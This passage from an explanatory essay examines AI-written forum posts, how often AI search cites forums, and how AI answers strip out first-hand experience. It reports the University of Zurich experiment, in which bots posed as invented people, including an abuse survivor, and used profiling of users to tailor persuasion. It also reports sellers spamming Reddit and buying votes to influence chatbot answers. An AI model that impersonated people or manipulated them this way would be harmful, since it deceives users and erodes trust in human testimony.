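Researchers at the University of Zurich went further than PhysicsForums, running dozens of bots with invented identities on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 AI comments. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one bot posed as a man who had been abused at 15. Others posed as people who worked with trauma patients, or as Black people opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. A separate AI model guessed each target's age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts so that some bots could tailor their arguments.

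The members had not consented. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the results would not be published. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the community can still serve its purpose if people no longer trust that they are talking to other people.

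Companies have a financial motive for planting opinions. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that sellers of peptides, short protein-like molecules that some people take in the hope of better health, spammed a Reddit community for "biohackers" to influence the answers from chatbots and Google. People may have written some of that spam, in which case the deception was about who was posting and why. Novaknown's commentary *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) estimates, from one seller's price per vote, that buying enough votes to make a planted post likely to be quoted costs about 40 cents.

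Reddit is fighting AI-generated marketing. According to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), sellers are interested in Reddit because company executives and outside studies rank it among the sources that chatbots cite most.

### How often AI search cites forums

How often AI search cites forums depends on the system and the question. Four sets of figures from 2026 show the range: *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026); *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026); *Answer Bubbles* (2026); and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, which reports a test by the AI company Oumi.

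| Source | Questions | AI system | Use of forums and social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 1,000 requests for advice, based on Reddit posts | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search | 0.4% of citations went to Reddit |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 712 on politics, health and the environment | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | About 2% of citations went to the most-cited social sites, including Reddit and YouTube |
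| *Answer Bubbles* | General searches, including sport and music | Google's AI Overviews | Facebook appeared for 10% of searches, Quora for 8% and Reddit for 7% |
| The Decoder | Short factual questions | Google's AI Overviews | Facebook was the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth |

Some rows count citations and others count searches, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Goyal and colleagues also used OpenAI's interface for programmers, which can behave differently from the ChatGPT app, and both of their models are now old. Still, the models hardly ever used Reddit, even for questions that people had originally asked there, and more often used sites such as those of the US tax authority and the Mayo Clinic. None of these figures measures how often AI search cites small specialist forums.

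Google's ordinary results, by contrast, included Reddit for 42% of searches in *Answer Bubbles*. In May 2026 Google moved its AI answers in the same direction. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) describes a new section of quotations from forums and social media, sometimes headed "Expert Advice". Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* adds that Google planned to show the writer's name, handle or community beside the links. ravenprp's false posts had both a handle and a community name. MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* notes that Google hasn't made clear how it decides who is an expert.

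A cited page may also have no human author. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages they could read, and it marked about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot and 7% for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector missed about 31% of the articles in a test set from sites known for publishing AI text.

### How faithfully AI search repeats what people wrote

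Goyal and colleagues looked most closely at Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search, which draws only on Reddit posts. They asked it 10,000 questions, three times each, and compared the comments it used with the other comments in the same threads.

It strongly favored comments with many votes, which makes bought votes more useful to a marketer. It also favored early comments. Those it used appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. The odds of selection were 45% lower for comments by the person who asked the question than for otherwise similar comments. Formal writing made a comment more likely to be selected, and the language of personal experience made it less likely.

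These preferences would work against the most useful post in the lathe thread. It came from the owner who found the pivot pin, who had asked the original question and returned late to describe their own experience. On Reddit, the early guess about worn parts would have had a better chance of reaching the answer. The communities in the study dealt with money, health, law and relationships, so the pattern might be weaker for repairs.

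The rewriting then removed most of the remaining signs of experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers based on them. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini also used far fewer of these words than the comments did. A drop in pronouns doesn't prove a loss of meaning, since "one owner fitted new springs" is as accurate as "I fitted new springs". But changing it to "fit new springs" turns one person's attempt into a general instruction. Reddit Answers links to its sources, so a careful reader can still check them.

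Links don't always support the answer, however. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 Google AI Overviews answered a factual question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Another AI model did the judging, and one unsupported side remark was enough to fail an answer. Google objected that the question set contained errors and didn't resemble real searches.

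### Whether advice needs someone who has tried it

Many people would say that a correct answer is just as useful whether a retired machinist or a program wrote it, and that manuals, measurements and experiments support it at least as well as somebody's memory. Others would say that for a rare practical problem there is often no manual or experiment to consult, so the only check is a report from someone who tried the fix.

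Suppose someone today wants to move a table of numbers from an HP 50g into a spreadsheet on a computer. They can answer part of the question without a first-hand account from another person. The manual is enough to reject the false FAQ, because it describes no spreadsheet. The calculator does have GET and PUT commands, but they read and write single items in a list or array. Free programs imitate the calculator on an ordinary computer, so an AI agent could even run the commands to see what they do. Despite its faults, ravenprp's reply was right that the Connectivity Kit exists.

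Suppose the kit doesn't recognize the calculator when the owner plugs it into a new Windows computer. HP wrote the manual long before that version of Windows existed, and a program that imitates the calculator can't reproduce a fault in the cable or the driver (the software that lets Windows talk to the device). A model can suggest several plausible fixes, but it can't determine which one works unless someone has connected a real HP 50g to a similar computer and reported the result.

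So the advice has to be tested against a known result. A machine could in principle run the test, but almost nobody ever will except people who still own an HP 50g calculator, which is why their reports are so valuable. Reports from people who still own old lathes are valuable for the same reason.

The owner can also test the advice, so such a report is still not the only check. A wrong suggestion about the calculator wastes a few minutes. One about a lathe may waste a day's work, and one about an unapproved drug could harm someone's health. A report from someone who has already tried the advice therefore matters more when testing it is expensive or dangerous.

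Honest personal reports can also be wrong. New springs did seem to improve the lathe, and a person who feels better after taking a peptide might have recovered anyway. A controlled trial is far better evidence about a drug than any number of forum posts, so experiments are preferable where they exist. That doesn't excuse inventing reports where they don't. A false report is worse than no report, because readers will think someone has done the test.

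### Labels, bans and proof of a human

Some forums require members to label AI text. A Science Forums moderator wrote in the thread *How LLMs lead crackpots astray* that AI text without a clear label counts as plagiarism and bad faith. Members can discuss AI text only in the section for speculation, and can't use it to support an argument elsewhere. Physics Stack Exchange is stricter and bars AI-written posts even if the poster discloses them, according to a staff comment in *Timeline for The rise of LLM-powered users*. A small piano forum is more relaxed. CyberGene wrote in *AI-generated content in replies, should it be allowed?* that no policy had been needed so far, and didn't mind members occasionally pasting in valid information or using AI to correct their grammar.

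Moderators can't enforce such rules reliably, because they are usually judging by style. computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) responds to a moderator who removed a post that looked machine-written, after which a crowd of new accounts showed up to defend its author. It advises forums to say that they put human writing first, admit that they can only do their best to recognize it, and let people appeal. It calls checking that every member is human unsustainable for a volunteer.

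Readers also judge by style, which is the idea behind signal compression on Stack Overflow. Hawk (2026) adds in *Are We All Going Bots**t Crazy?*, written for Discourse, that polished replies can overshadow more accurate posts by people who write less well.

Larger platforms can demand proof of personhood, a check that a real person controls an account. Reddit asks for it only when it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown. A universal check would make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts, but it would also put off newcomers and worry people who post anonymously about their health. It wouldn't stop a verified person from pasting in a chatbot's answer. It also wouldn't have helped at PhysicsForums, where a real person had opened ravenprp's account and the owner added the posts directly to the database.

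Protection against a forum's owner has to come from outside the forum. The Wayback Machine's 2019 copy of one profile did more to expose the false posts than any rule on the site, so blocking the Internet Archive also makes false posts harder to expose. An owner could also regularly publish a digital fingerprint of the archive, a short code computed from all its posts. If someone later added a post dated 2007, the code recomputed from the older posts would no longer match the published one. Honest deletions would also change the code, so the owner would need to record them. The fingerprint would prove that a post is as old as it appears, but not that a person wrote it.

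Forum software is making threads easier for AI to read. Discourse's *Markdown Endpoints* (2026) announces that the software now offers every thread as plain structured text, without a web page's layout code. The company turned this on for all the forums it hosts, and owners can switch it off. An AI agent that requests a thread this way gets the complete conversation, including any correction at the end. But the software passes on whatever names and dates are in the database, so a backdated post would look as genuine as it does on the web page.

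Owners may also wonder what they gain from AI crawlers. In a discussion of Discourse's earlier advice on AI agents, a forum owner on the company's support site (2026) asked why they should let the crawlers flood their server. Plain text reduces the amount of data sent, but the server still has to fetch the posts.

Stack Overflow has tried giving AI agents their own place to post. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* discusses Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents mostly post short notes on what they have learned instead of questions and answers. An agent that has run a piece of code can truthfully report what happened, and readers know that a program wrote the report.
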